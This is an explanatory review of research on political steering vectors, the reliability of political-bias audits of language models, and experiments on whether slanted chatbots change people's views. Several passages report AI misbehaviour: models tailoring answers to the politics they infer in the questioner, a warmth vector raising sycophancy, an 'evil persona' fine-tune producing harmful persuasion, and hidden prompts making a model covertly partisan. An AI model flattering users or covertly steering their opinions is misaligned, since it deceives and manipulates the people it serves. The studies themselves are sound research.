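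Agreement can't be the whole explanation, though. When Hu and colleagues asked the model about the social effects of taxing the rich to help the poor, steering it to the right made "negative" a more likely next word in its later layers. A vector for agreement alone would have favored "positive." In the last two layers, "subject" replaced "negative," apparently as the start of an answer that the question is subjective. A few examples can't show how much of the vector is economic opinion and how much is agreement.

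### Emotions that move policy answers

A steering vector built only to represent an emotion can still shift a model's political answers. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues added emotion vectors to three models and gave the models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a voter's views on policy statements with those of the parties. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions moved individual answers to the left and negative emotions moved them to the right.

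Steering changed policy answers but not party rankings, which stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. A ranking changes only if enough answers do. Suppose a model agrees with one party on 28 of 40 statements and with another on 18. If three answers switch from the first party's position to the second's, the totals become 25 and 21, and the order is unchanged. A study that reported only the closest party would have missed the effect on policy answers.

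The other two models barely varied their answers. Qwen 2.5 7B was locked into one answer on 89 percent of the statements and Gemma 2 9B on 95 percent. The result for emotions therefore depends on a single model.

Hollbeck and colleagues also made a moral reasoning vector that runs from judging acts by rules to judging them by their consequences. In Mistral, this vector changed answers to moral questions in the predicted direction, with a correlation of −0.97 between steering strength and moral stance. It did not carry over to either of their political tests, and in effect it served as an unrelated control. If it disturbed Mistral about as much as the emotion vectors did, the political shifts those vectors produced came from something more specific than disturbance.

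If the conservative texts used to compute a political vector are angrier than the liberal ones, the vector includes anger, and anger alone might push some answers to the right. A shift in answers could also come from agreement, since a cheerful model may accept more proposals. Researchers could check for such effects by adding the vector while the model writes about gardening or football. If the mood of the writing changes, the vector contains more than politics.

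### How often a push goes the wrong way

A steering vector can shift a model in the intended direction on average but still shift it the other way on many prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each of 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 question pairs per behavior, and tested each vector on 500 other questions. The behaviors included being politically liberal, opposing LGBTQ rights and wanting abortion to be illegal.

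For each question, they used the scores that the model gives to possible answers before it turns them into probabilities:

m = score of the target answer − score of the other answer

They subtracted the value of m without steering from its value with steering. A negative result means that the vector made the target answer less likely relative to the other one. This happened on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3 percent for the best behavior to 50 percent for the worst, which is what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behavior. A negative result doesn't necessarily reverse the answer, since the target answer may only go from very likely to slightly less likely.

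Braun and colleagues identified two signs of an unreliable vector that researchers can check for before steering. One is that the individual differences in activations point in many directions, so they largely cancel out when averaged.

Braun measured this cancellation in a longer account of the experiments. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the individual differences are equally long, their average cosine similarity to the vector is one divided by this ratio. That gives about 0.5 (60 degrees) for the most steerable behaviors and less than 0.25 (more than 75 degrees) for the least steerable, so even a good steering vector only roughly summarizes its training examples.

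The other sign is overlap between the two kinds of answer along the vector. Braun and colleagues measured their separation as

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two kinds of answer along the vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ measure how widely each kind is spread. Behaviors with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

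The difference in means seems to separate partisan tweets poorly. Tam's figure for the probability that it ranks a Republican tweet above a Democratic one is 0.715. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are only about 0.8 standard deviations apart (d′ ≈ 0.8). Tam instead steered with a logistic probe, which separated the tweets much better, but Braun found that such probes can separate the answers completely even for behaviors that steer poorly.

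Different prompts can also produce quite different vectors for the same behavior. Braun and colleagues tried seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07, which is almost perpendicular, to 0.86. On average the vectors steered about equally well, and behaviors that were easy to steer with one format tended to be easy with the others. But the formats often worked on different questions, and with some pairs, one format tended to succeed where the other failed. A behavior therefore has no single steering vector, and two researchers with "liberal" vectors may be steering in nearly unrelated directions.

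### "Ideological depth"

The average of one third covers behaviors as different as political liberalism and an interest in music. *Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) reports separate results for the political statements from two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers computed vectors from 874 of the same 1,000 statements on political liberalism and tested both models on the other 126.

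Across layers, steering in either direction kept Llama's probability of giving the liberal answer between 80 and 96 percent, while Gemma's ranged from 45 to nearly 100 percent. Gemma still moved more after allowing for where each model started. The odds of a liberal answer changed by at most a factor of six in Llama, and by a factor of about 120 in Gemma if "nearly 100" means 99 percent.

Steering more strongly away from liberalism affected the two models differently. Gemma gave more conservative answers, while Llama increasingly refused to answer. Steering away from liberal answers therefore doesn't always produce conservative ones. A study that counted every non-liberal answer as conservative would have recorded Llama's refusals as a shift to the right.

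Kabir and colleagues attribute the contrast to "ideological depth," which combines how many political concepts a model represents with how well it can follow ideological instructions without refusing. They counted concepts with sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Tam used to split activations into features, and report that Gemma has 7.3 times as many political features as Llama. But this figure includes every feature that was active on a political statement, including any for grammar or general vocabulary. When they counted only features that were more active with liberal answers than with conservative ones, Gemma had 2 to 2.4 times as many.

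Even this smaller ratio may partly reflect the autoencoders, because their designers influence how many features are active at once. Llama's autoencoder also came from the base model, which had not yet had the training that turned it into a chatbot and probably taught it to refuse some requests. It is also unclear whether Gemma's features affect the output more than Llama's. Gemma's strongest feature scored 0.88 and Llama's 0.25, but Llama's average was higher (0.018 against 0.002).

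Kabir and colleagues conclude that Llama's refusals show a lack of political understanding instead of a deliberate safeguard. This is hard to reconcile with the refusals, which came mostly on socially disputed topics and especially when Llama was told to answer as a conservative. Safety training that discourages offensive remarks about minorities would produce the same pattern in a model with plenty of political knowledge. Two models are also too few to show that depth and steerability go together. According to the abstract, removing a core political feature changed a "deep" model's reasoning on related topics. That experiment could help, but the main text gives no results for it.

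### Side effects and separating attributes

A vector can have its intended effect and also change other behavior. Braun and colleagues cite work by Stickland and colleagues in which steering modestly reduced performance on other tasks, and Dang and colleagues' vectors for cultural values likewise lowered scores on general knowledge. These losses matter when researchers interpret political answers, because steering may also change an answer by impairing the model's comprehension of the question.

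Related attributes are especially hard to separate. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on sycophancy and warmth. Steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 85 to 46 percent, but also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5 percent. Adding a warmth vector at the same time raised warmth only to 30 percent.

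Ogasawara and colleagues then rewrote the activations so that each trait had its own coordinate, changed the coordinates separately, and converted the result back. Compared with the ordinary combination of vectors, warmth rose to 42 percent and sycophancy stayed at 51.5 percent. Warmth was still well below its original level, and the researchers suggest the two traits are partly inseparable.

They also changed how the push works. Ordinary steering moves every activation by the same amount, so an activation that already lies far to one side goes further still. Their alternative moves each activation to a chosen position:

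h′ = h + (t − h·u)u

The value t is the desired position along the unit direction u. Applying the change twice has the same effect as applying it once. Setting t to zero gives ablation, but a researcher could instead set t halfway between the averages for the two sides. The choice of t controls where the activation ends up along u, but it can't correct a direction that mixes politics with something else.

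Researchers could use the same approach to separate economic views from religious ones, or ideology from anger. For each attribute, they would need a vector that captures only that attribute, which is the original problem. They would also have to decide what belongs to the concept. Among American politicians, conservatism and religiosity are correlated, so removing the religious part of a conservative vector might make it measure economic opinion more precisely but represent American conservatives less accurately.

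### What a successful push proves

If a vector shifts a model's answers, and control directions that affect unrelated text equally do not, then the vector has a specific causal influence on the output. The model still may not rely on that direction without steering, because steering can put the activations in a state that ordinary text would never produce.

It also doesn't establish that the vector's name is right. Hollbeck and colleagues changed policy answers by steering with emotion vectors, and a researcher who had seen only those answers might have called the same vectors political. It would be safer to name the vector after its source, such as "the difference between Republican and Democratic tweets," and leave open which parts of that difference affect the model's answers.

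Saying that a steering vector captures a political belief is an even stronger claim, because someone who holds a political belief usually applies it across related questions. Llama 2 did not do this in Zhang's experiments. When steered to the right, it called more statements liberal and wrote more conservative versions of supposedly neutral text, but it also became more likely to predict that a conservative would vote for Joe Biden.

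## Can a model's political position be measured?

Researchers can measure how a model responds to a given set of political requests, but no test has produced a single position that holds across question formats, wordings and users. Most tests put most models left of center, but how far left, and which models are exceptions, depends heavily on the test. This is also a problem for steering research, because many experiments measure the effect of a prompt or a vector by how much it changes a test score.

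### How the tests compute a score

The most common test is a forced-choice questionnaire. On the Political Compass Test, a respondent has to pick one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree," to each of 62 statements. There is no neutral option. The scoring rule is proprietary, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the test's website. They found that each score is a simple sum:

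score = constant + w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + … + w₆₂(a₆₂)

Here a₁ is the answer to the first statement and w₁(a₁) is the number of points for that answer. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Both scores run from −10 to 10. Switching between the two extreme answers to a statement changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47, so switching nine economic answers can move a model's economic score by half the scale.

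Other questionnaires come from opinion surveys, so a model's answers can be compared with those of real people. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 1,540 questions from a Pew Research Center survey panel and calculated whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. If a model answers "yes" to a question 90 percent of the time, and 80 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans do, the model is 10 points from the Democrats and 60 from the Republicans. Depending on the model, the answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57 to 63 percent of all the questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

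The second kind of test has the model write something, and then a person or another model judges the text. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models for Swedish essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts about policy proposals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then sorted the texts. A text earned 2 points if it gave only arguments for the proposal, 1 if it was mostly in favor, 0 if it was balanced or unclear, −1 if it was mostly against and −2 if it gave only arguments against. A model's position on an issue is the average over its texts, leaving out refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts entirely in favor, 1 mostly in favor, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against:

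(2·11 + 1·1 + 0·25 − 1·17 − 2·20) / 74 = −0.46

The average looks like mild opposition, but 31 of the 74 texts were completely one-sided, and they did not all take the same side.

In the third kind of test, ordinary citizens judge the models' answers. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans anonymized answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They collected 180,126 head-to-head evaluations from 10,007 people, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The simplest score is how often raters call a model's answer the more left-leaning of the two. This score only ranks the models against each other, so to locate the middle, researchers must also ask raters whether an answer is slanted at all.

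Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. The agreement across parties rules out the explanation that Republicans simply see bias everywhere, but it does not show what caused the impression, which could be a one-sided argument, a partisan phrase or an accurate fact that happens to help one party.

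### When a model doesn't have to choose

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, made the first full case against the questionnaires. They found 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass Test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answer options.

Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the same statements and options without that pressure. Three of the four GPT versions and a model called Zephyr gave no usable answers. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave usable answers to 76 percent of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 63 presented arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side and only 6 were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore excludes what these models did most often without pressure, which was to present both sides.

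The results also depended on how the prompt tried to force a choice. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to choose, but mostly stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The two GPT-4 versions gave almost no usable answers under any of the four forcing prompts.

Even small changes in wording moved the scores. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question and tried them on the two models that complied best. Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social one when they asked for its "perspective" on each statement, but −6.0 and −3.5 when they asked how it "perceives" the statement. Those two results are farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for the 2020 election. Across the ten versions, Mistral's answers contradicted each other on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5's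 on 23.

Finally, they asked the two models to write opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in the written one. Mistral did the same on 23 statements, and neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement.

Röttger and colleagues describe the written answers as more right-leaning and more libertarian. The libertarian shift may come from the questionnaire. By Debevc and colleagues' count, agreeing moves the score toward authoritarian on 31 of the 43 social statements, or 72 percent, so a model that disagreed more often would seem to become more libertarian. The reported percentages correspond to libertarian shifts in 11 of GPT-3.5's 13 reversals on social statements and 9 of Mistral's 13, which is about what more frequent disagreement alone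 would produce. The economic statements are evenly balanced, so this doesn't explain the rightward shift, but that shift rests on only 4 of 6 reversals in one model and 7 of 10 in the other.

Writing before choosing can also move a model left. When Debevc and colleagues let Qwen models reason at length before picking an option, the models scored 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than when they picked directly, though only 12 prompts per model were comparable.

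These models are now old, and Röttger and colleagues expected later ones to be more stable. Their main recommendation, which does not depend on the models' age, is that researchers test the kind of request users actually make, vary the wording, and limit their conclusions to the setting they tested.

### Reversing the answer options

Some models favor an answer because of its place in the list or its letter, which can look like a political leaning. A model that always chose the first option on the Political Compass Test would score 0 on the economic axis but more than 4 points from 0 on the social axis, because the social statements are unevenly worded.

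Debevc and colleagues dealt with this by asking every question in four forms. The first is the original. The second reverses the order of the answers, so that "strongly agree" comes first. The third reverses the letters, so that the first answer is D and the last is A, and the fourth reverses both. A model that always picks the first option chooses "strongly disagree" in two of the four forms and "strongly agree" in the other two. So does a model that always picks the letter A. For a statement on which those answers are worth −0.5 and 0.5 points relative to the midpoint, the average is

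(−0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0

The same happens on every statement, so a model with no response to the content ends up at the center of the compass. (The method does not cancel a habit of agreeing, since "agree" keeps its meaning wherever it stands.)

A score near zero is ambiguous because it can come from a moderate model or from one whose answers don't depend on the statements. Debevc and colleagues separated the two by measuring the share of individual answers that pointed toward the libertarian left, which would be 50 percent by chance. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of their eight models, was near the center of the compass, and its share was exactly 50 percent on both axes. In the largest Gemma, 71 percent of the economic answers and 70 percent of the social ones pointed that way. The small model was near the center because its answers barely depended on what the statements said, not because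 it was moderate.

In *Multilingual Political Views*, larger models usually scored further toward the libertarian left, which is a common finding. Some of that trend could come from larger models answering the questions consistently enough to get a meaningful score, rather than from size making models more political.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found the same ambiguity in two-option tests of values. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, eight about trade-offs at work and ten based on psychological theories of values and morality, and swapped the options in half of the trials. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 trials with the original order and in all 20 with the options swapped. It therefore chose each value exactly half the time, as a model that weighed the two equally might. Won and colleagues recommend that researchers report the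 share of questions on which a model keeps the same letter after the swap. Without that figure, researchers can classify a model as neutral when its answers don't depend on what the options say.

### Do the questionnaires measure politics?

Different political questionnaires should give consistent results for the same model. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, using 26 models and three online tests: the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8values. The economic scores were closely correlated across the three tests (0.91 to 0.92), but the social scores were not. The Political Compass's social axis runs from libertarian to authoritarian, but scores on it were unrelated to SapplyValues' measure of authority (0.03) and closely related to that test's measure of cultural progressivism (0.72).

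Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for language models, the Political Compass social axis captures cultural values more than attitudes to authority. Their correlations could also be explained by a fault in the SapplyValues authority scale. The Political Compass social axis correlates at 0.74 with the 8values measure of authority, about as strongly as with progressivism. The SapplyValues measure fails to match either the Political Compass axis or the 8values measure (−0.19 with the latter).

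The questionnaire can also miss a view that a model expresses. Debevc and colleagues told models to answer as an economically left-wing authoritarian. Excluding the smallest model, an average of 74 percent of the economic answers moved left, but only 48 percent of the social answers moved toward authoritarianism, no better than chance. The models hardly ever refused. Gemma, for example, rejected "an eye for an eye", arguing that society should address the social causes of crime. The test scores that answer as libertarian, although many left-wing authoritarians could have given the same reason.

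The instruction that introduces the statements can also create apparent views. One version told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter." In chat, it moved the social score by 0.6 to 3.1 points in all 12 model variants. It seems to have increased agreement in general, since the models also agreed more that one-party states are efficient and that astrology explains things accurately.

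Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that fine-tuning changed models' scores significantly, but that training on political text did not shift them differently from training on neutral text. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on conservative posts and sees its score change therefore needs to fine-tune a second model on neutral text, such as recipes, before attributing the change to the posts' politics.

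A questionnaire score would still be useful if it predicted how a model behaves on other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the slant of 1,063 news articles, and the models' positions on the questionnaires did not significantly predict their rating errors. A modest relationship would be hard to detect with 26 models, most of them in the same corner of the political compass, but the study provides no evidence that left-scoring models misjudge the news in a left-wing way.

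### Why one study credits the model and another the prompt

The choice of model accounted for 90 to 98 percent of the variance in scores in the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, mentioned earlier, but less than 3 percent in the persona audit by Bućan and colleagues. The results differ because the two studies varied different things.

Sakhawat and colleagues used seven of their models for this test and put ten openings before the questions, all with the same meaning and none with a persona. The openings accounted for less than 2 percent of the variance. Bućan and colleagues varied the persona instead. The same two models can produce both results. Suppose they normally score −4 and −2 on an economic scale, a variance of 1. If rewording moves each score up or down by 0.2 points, it adds a variance of 0.04, and the choice of model accounts for 96 percent of the total. If personas move each score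 up or down by 6 points, they add a variance of 36, and the choice of model accounts for less than 3 percent.

Neither percentage gives the number of points a score moves. Sakhawat and colleagues took their openings from Röttger and colleagues, who had found that wording matters a lot, and both findings can be right. When models are far apart, an effect of about a point is a small share of the variance, but it could still change where a single model appears to stand. Newer models may also answer more consistently than the two that Röttger and colleagues tested with reworded questions.

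### The questioner the model imagines

Users often reveal their own politics in a prompt, which is a bigger change than a neutral rewording but a smaller one than a full persona. Törnberg and Schimmel asked their questions again with the preface "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On the 500 most partisan survey questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 percent, depending on the model, to 14–43 percent. On the Political Compass statements, which they scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right), GPT-5's score moved from −1.07 to 0.47.

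A progressive Democrat's preface raised the share of Democratic-leaning answers to only 85–93 percent. Törnberg and Schimmel measured the distance between the models' answers and those of survey respondents, and put the rightward shift at eight times the leftward one. This is partly because the models started near the Democratic end and had little room to move further left. The asymmetry is much smaller when measured in odds. At the midpoint of each range, the progressive preface tripled the odds of a Democratic-leaning answer, and the conservative one cut them to about a seventh.

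Their explanation is that the models already answer as if the questioner leans left. When they asked the models who the questioner probably was, 94 percent of the answers were a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models picked the Democratic answer as the one the questioner wanted to hear 75 percent of the time with no preface, 87 percent with the progressive preface and 19 percent with the conservative one.

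If this is right, an audit partly measures the model's guess about the auditor. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that what a model says a questioner wants may not determine its answer. A model with left-leaning defaults might also give its own answer when asked to guess what the questioner wants. Introducing the questioner as a university researcher changed the answers very little, which could mean that the model had already assumed this or that it doesn't adjust its answers for researchers. Some models may also have treated the conservative preface as a request to answer like a conservative, which would make it a short persona prompt.

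Either way, a conservative who mentions their politics may get quite different answers from the ones in a published audit, so a single score poorly predicts what that person will read.

### Swedish texts and the political middle

The Swedish study, which Röttger co-wrote, followed his advice to test what users ask for. Bruinsma and colleagues chose 107 proposals before the parliamentary election of September 2026, 97 of them from voting advice applications. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, favorable and unfavorable), which made 148,302 requests across the six models.

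Under the neutral framing, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on 9, and on 50 it wrote mostly texts that gave only arguments in favor. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. The lack of opposition probably doesn't mean that the models support all 107 policies. In the English example that Bruinsma and colleagues give, the neutral request is for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro," which already invites support.

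The bias toward agreeing shows up on two proposals about gender. The five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a repeal that the two most socially conservative parties support. A model with settled views on the subject would be unlikely to favor both.

Grok scored −0.46 on the first proposal and 1.92 on the second, so it was on the conservative side whether that meant opposing a proposal or supporting it. This is the best evidence in the study that Grok differs politically. Grok also showed stronger support for deporting dual citizens (1.55, against an average of 0.68 for the other models) and banning burqas in public (1.36 against 0.54), but this is weaker evidence because it wrote more one-sided supportive texts in general.

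Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, whose positions they coded as −2, −1, 1 or 2. The distance between a model and a party is the average gap between their positions on the 97 proposals from the voting applications. These are the distances to five of the parties, from left to right:

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Center Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
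|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The center-left Social Democrats were nominally closest to every model, though the center-right Moderates were practically tied with them in Grok's case.

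The distances also depend on how emphatically each party answered. A model that wrote only balanced text would score 0 on every proposal, and its distance to a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. A party that often answered "agree" would seem closer to the model than one that often answered "completely agree," regardless of policy. GPT's text was mostly balanced, so its distances may reflect little besides how emphatically the parties answered.

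Comparing two models' distances to the same party largely avoids this problem, because the party's emphasis is the same for both. Grok is 0.20 further from the Left Party than Claude is, and 0.15 closer to the nationalist Sweden Democrats.

The headline of Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) therefore goes somewhat beyond the data. A model can score in the middle by writing balanced text, or by supporting some left-wing and some right-wing proposals. Bućan and colleagues cite work by Aldahoul and colleagues in which moderate averages hid opposite extremes on single topics. The scoring was also done by one language model, whose accuracy on these texts is unknown because human coders had not finished checking a sample of 540. In the 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-4 matched human labels at least 99 percent of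 the time, but on the easier question of whether a text agreed or disagreed.

### Why audits disagree about Grok and ChatGPT

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of the two encyclopedias, describes the evidence on Grok's political leaning as mixed. It cites one evaluation that places Grok within the left-leaning majority and another in which Grok was the only right-leaning model of eight.

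*PoliticsBench* (2026) suggests one reason. It took eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven of them averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their standard deviation was 31, nearly four times that of most other models. A model with such varied scores can score as liberal or conservative depending on which topics a test includes. A questionnaire heavy on migration, crime and gender would probably put Grok further right than one about taxes and welfare.

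Studies of ChatGPT differ on whether it leans left or is neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel found GPT-5 clearly left of center, while GPT was the most balanced model in the Swedish study. The question format can explain much of the difference, since even a small lean can decide every answer when a model has to choose between fixed options.

The Americans in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study also read free text, so the format can't explain why they rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral. Those results came out in May 2025, and the Swedish study used a GPT version from May 2026, so OpenAI may have changed its models in between. The studies also used different measures. Bruinsma and colleagues' classifier checked whether a text gave arguments for both sides, but a text can do that and still strike an American reader as partisan because of its tone,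 its examples or the side it presents first. In the American study, a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans, so at least some of it came from how the models wrote by default.

Across the larger comparisons, the leftward tendency is more consistent than any model's rank. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and Lee, 2024) scored models on the direction and consistency of their answers, without using personas or ideological categories. Most models still came out center-left or left.

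### Testing the model or the product

Nearly all of these audits used a programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts straight to a model. People mostly use apps, which can add a system prompt, search results, saved preferences and earlier conversations. Bruinsma and colleagues sent each request once, with no history. In the Chalmers announcement, Bruinsma points out that a regular user's history becomes part of what the model responds to, and the team plans to study this next.

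Won and colleagues compared the two kinds of access directly, using dilemmas about values instead of politics. They measured how decisively a model favored one option, on a scale from 0 to 1. Through Anthropic's subscription client, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and chose the same letter after the options were swapped on 61 percent of the dilemmas. Through the API, it scored 0.66 and did so on 39 percent. The same model could therefore look neutral through the client and opinionated through the API. Won and colleagues argue only that the client's low score was invalid, because the model had so often picked a letter instead of a value. They do not regard the API result as the model's true values.

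The gap could be larger for politics, since a user's history often reveals which side they are on. If one sentence from a self-described Republican can move a model across the midpoint, months of saved conversations might do so without the user asking. Operators can also change the product without changing the model. When someone altered Grok's prompt in May 2025, an audit through the API would have missed the remarks about South Africa unless the API used the same prompt.

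Testing products is harder than testing an interface. Researchers would need to use accounts with different histories and repeat the tests over time, because a company can quickly change a system prompt. Each result would describe one product, for one kind of user, on the day of the test.

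## Do steered models change people's minds?

A language model instructed to argue for one side of a political issue usually moves people toward that side. In the largest study, the average shift was about nine points on a 100-point scale right after the conversation. A follow-up with one model found that roughly 40 percent of its effect remained a month later. Nearly all the evidence comes from models that researchers steered with prompts or further training. No published trial appears to have tested whether a model steered with a political vector changes anyone's opinion.

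### The missing trial

In the nearest thing to such a trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered a model's warmth. They trained a vector that adjusts how much Llama 3.1 70B behaves like a friend, for example by joking and claiming to have feelings. Across two trials, 3,534 British adults talked to the model at one of five steering strengths, some once and others every weekday for four weeks. About half discussed UK policy, and the model always argued for a proposal. The researchers recorded people's support for each proposal before and after the conversation. However, they report results only on matters such as attachment, mood and beliefs about AI, and leave influence to a separate paper.

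Their preparatory tests suggest that a vector could affect people differently from a prompt. They simulated users who asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for instance by acting more like a tool. The vector-steered model's friendliness changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while that of prompted models changed by 3.9 to 4.5. Users may therefore find it harder to talk a vector-steered chatbot out of a political slant. The warmth vector also raised sycophancy from 37 percent at the coldest setting to 89 percent at the warmest, so even a vector with no political content could affect a political conversation.

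However, a vector may change a model's answers without making it try to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) added vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas and counted how often the models tried to persuade users without being asked. The models took on the personas but did not consistently attempt persuasion more often. Fine-tuning on text from the evil persona did lead to harmful persuasion. If political vectors work the same way, their effect on people's views would depend on whether slanted answers can persuade without open argument.

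### Slanted answers and open argument

Some early experiments suggested that a model's slant is enough to change people's minds. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) gave people a writing assistant that favored one side of a question about social media. Of the full sentences it suggested, 86 percent took the intended side. The assistant affected users' own views, although most users were unaware of its slant and believed that it had not influenced their argument.

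*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested partisan slant on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Hidden instructions made GPT-3.5 liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, people used it to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to end. Most treated it like a search engine, and 81 percent began by asking what the topic was.

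Compared with the neutral model, the partisan models significantly moved opinions in their own direction in five of the eight combinations of party, topic and slant. The largest effect multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by about four. Fisher and colleagues report the effects as odds, not as points on their seven-point scale. On topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral model moved people in both parties to the left, so the liberal model could add little.

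In the other task, people acted as a mayor and divided money among four services before and after talking to the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and raised veterans' services by 5.5 and public safety by 3.0. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and welfare by 3.4, mostly by cutting public safety. These figures compare each group with its own first budget, so they include any change the neutral model would also have caused. People probably hold weaker views on an imaginary city's budget than on abortion or immigration.

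A later trial separated the effect of a model's default lean from that of an instruction to argue. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, chose the models whose survey answers were furthest to the left or right on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They had 1,523 Americans discuss proposals on these topics with the models for three minutes each and say whether they supported the proposals. Some models had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, and others only had to stay on topic.

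Overall, the instruction added 10.6 percentage points to the shift toward the model's side. Without it, the estimated shift was −0.2 points. Models that argued the conservative side roughly doubled the odds that a person would take the conservative side (odds ratio 2.16), and models that argued the liberal side cut those odds by about a third (0.65).

An unsteered model could still have a small influence. If opinion is evenly divided initially, the margin of error allows a shift of roughly two points toward either side. That would be similar to the effect of an average campaign advertisement on people's vote, which is 0.7 to 2.3 points in the studies that Aldahoul and colleagues cite. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) did report that conversations about Joe Biden and Donald Trump influenced voters, but in that experiment the model began with each person's reasons for preferring one of the candidates.

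It is also unclear how slanted the unsteered conversations were. Aldahoul and colleagues gave several models 883 political questions from real ChatGPT users, and a panel of three models judged 64 to 81 percent of the answers neutral, depending on the model. Models that pick a side in a forced-choice survey may still write balanced text, so people in the trial may have seen little slant. A political vector could produce much more slant than a model's default lean, and Fisher and colleagues' results suggest this might be enough to shift people's views on unfamiliar topics.

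A chatbot can also be slanted only in what it emphasizes. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, built three chatbots that gave the same facts about US defense spending. One framed them in favor of cuts, one in favor of increases, and one neutrally. The 336 participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8 before and after the conversation. Compared with the neutral group, people who talked to the pro-cuts chatbot ended up wanting less spending, and those who talked to the pro-increase chatbot wanted more.

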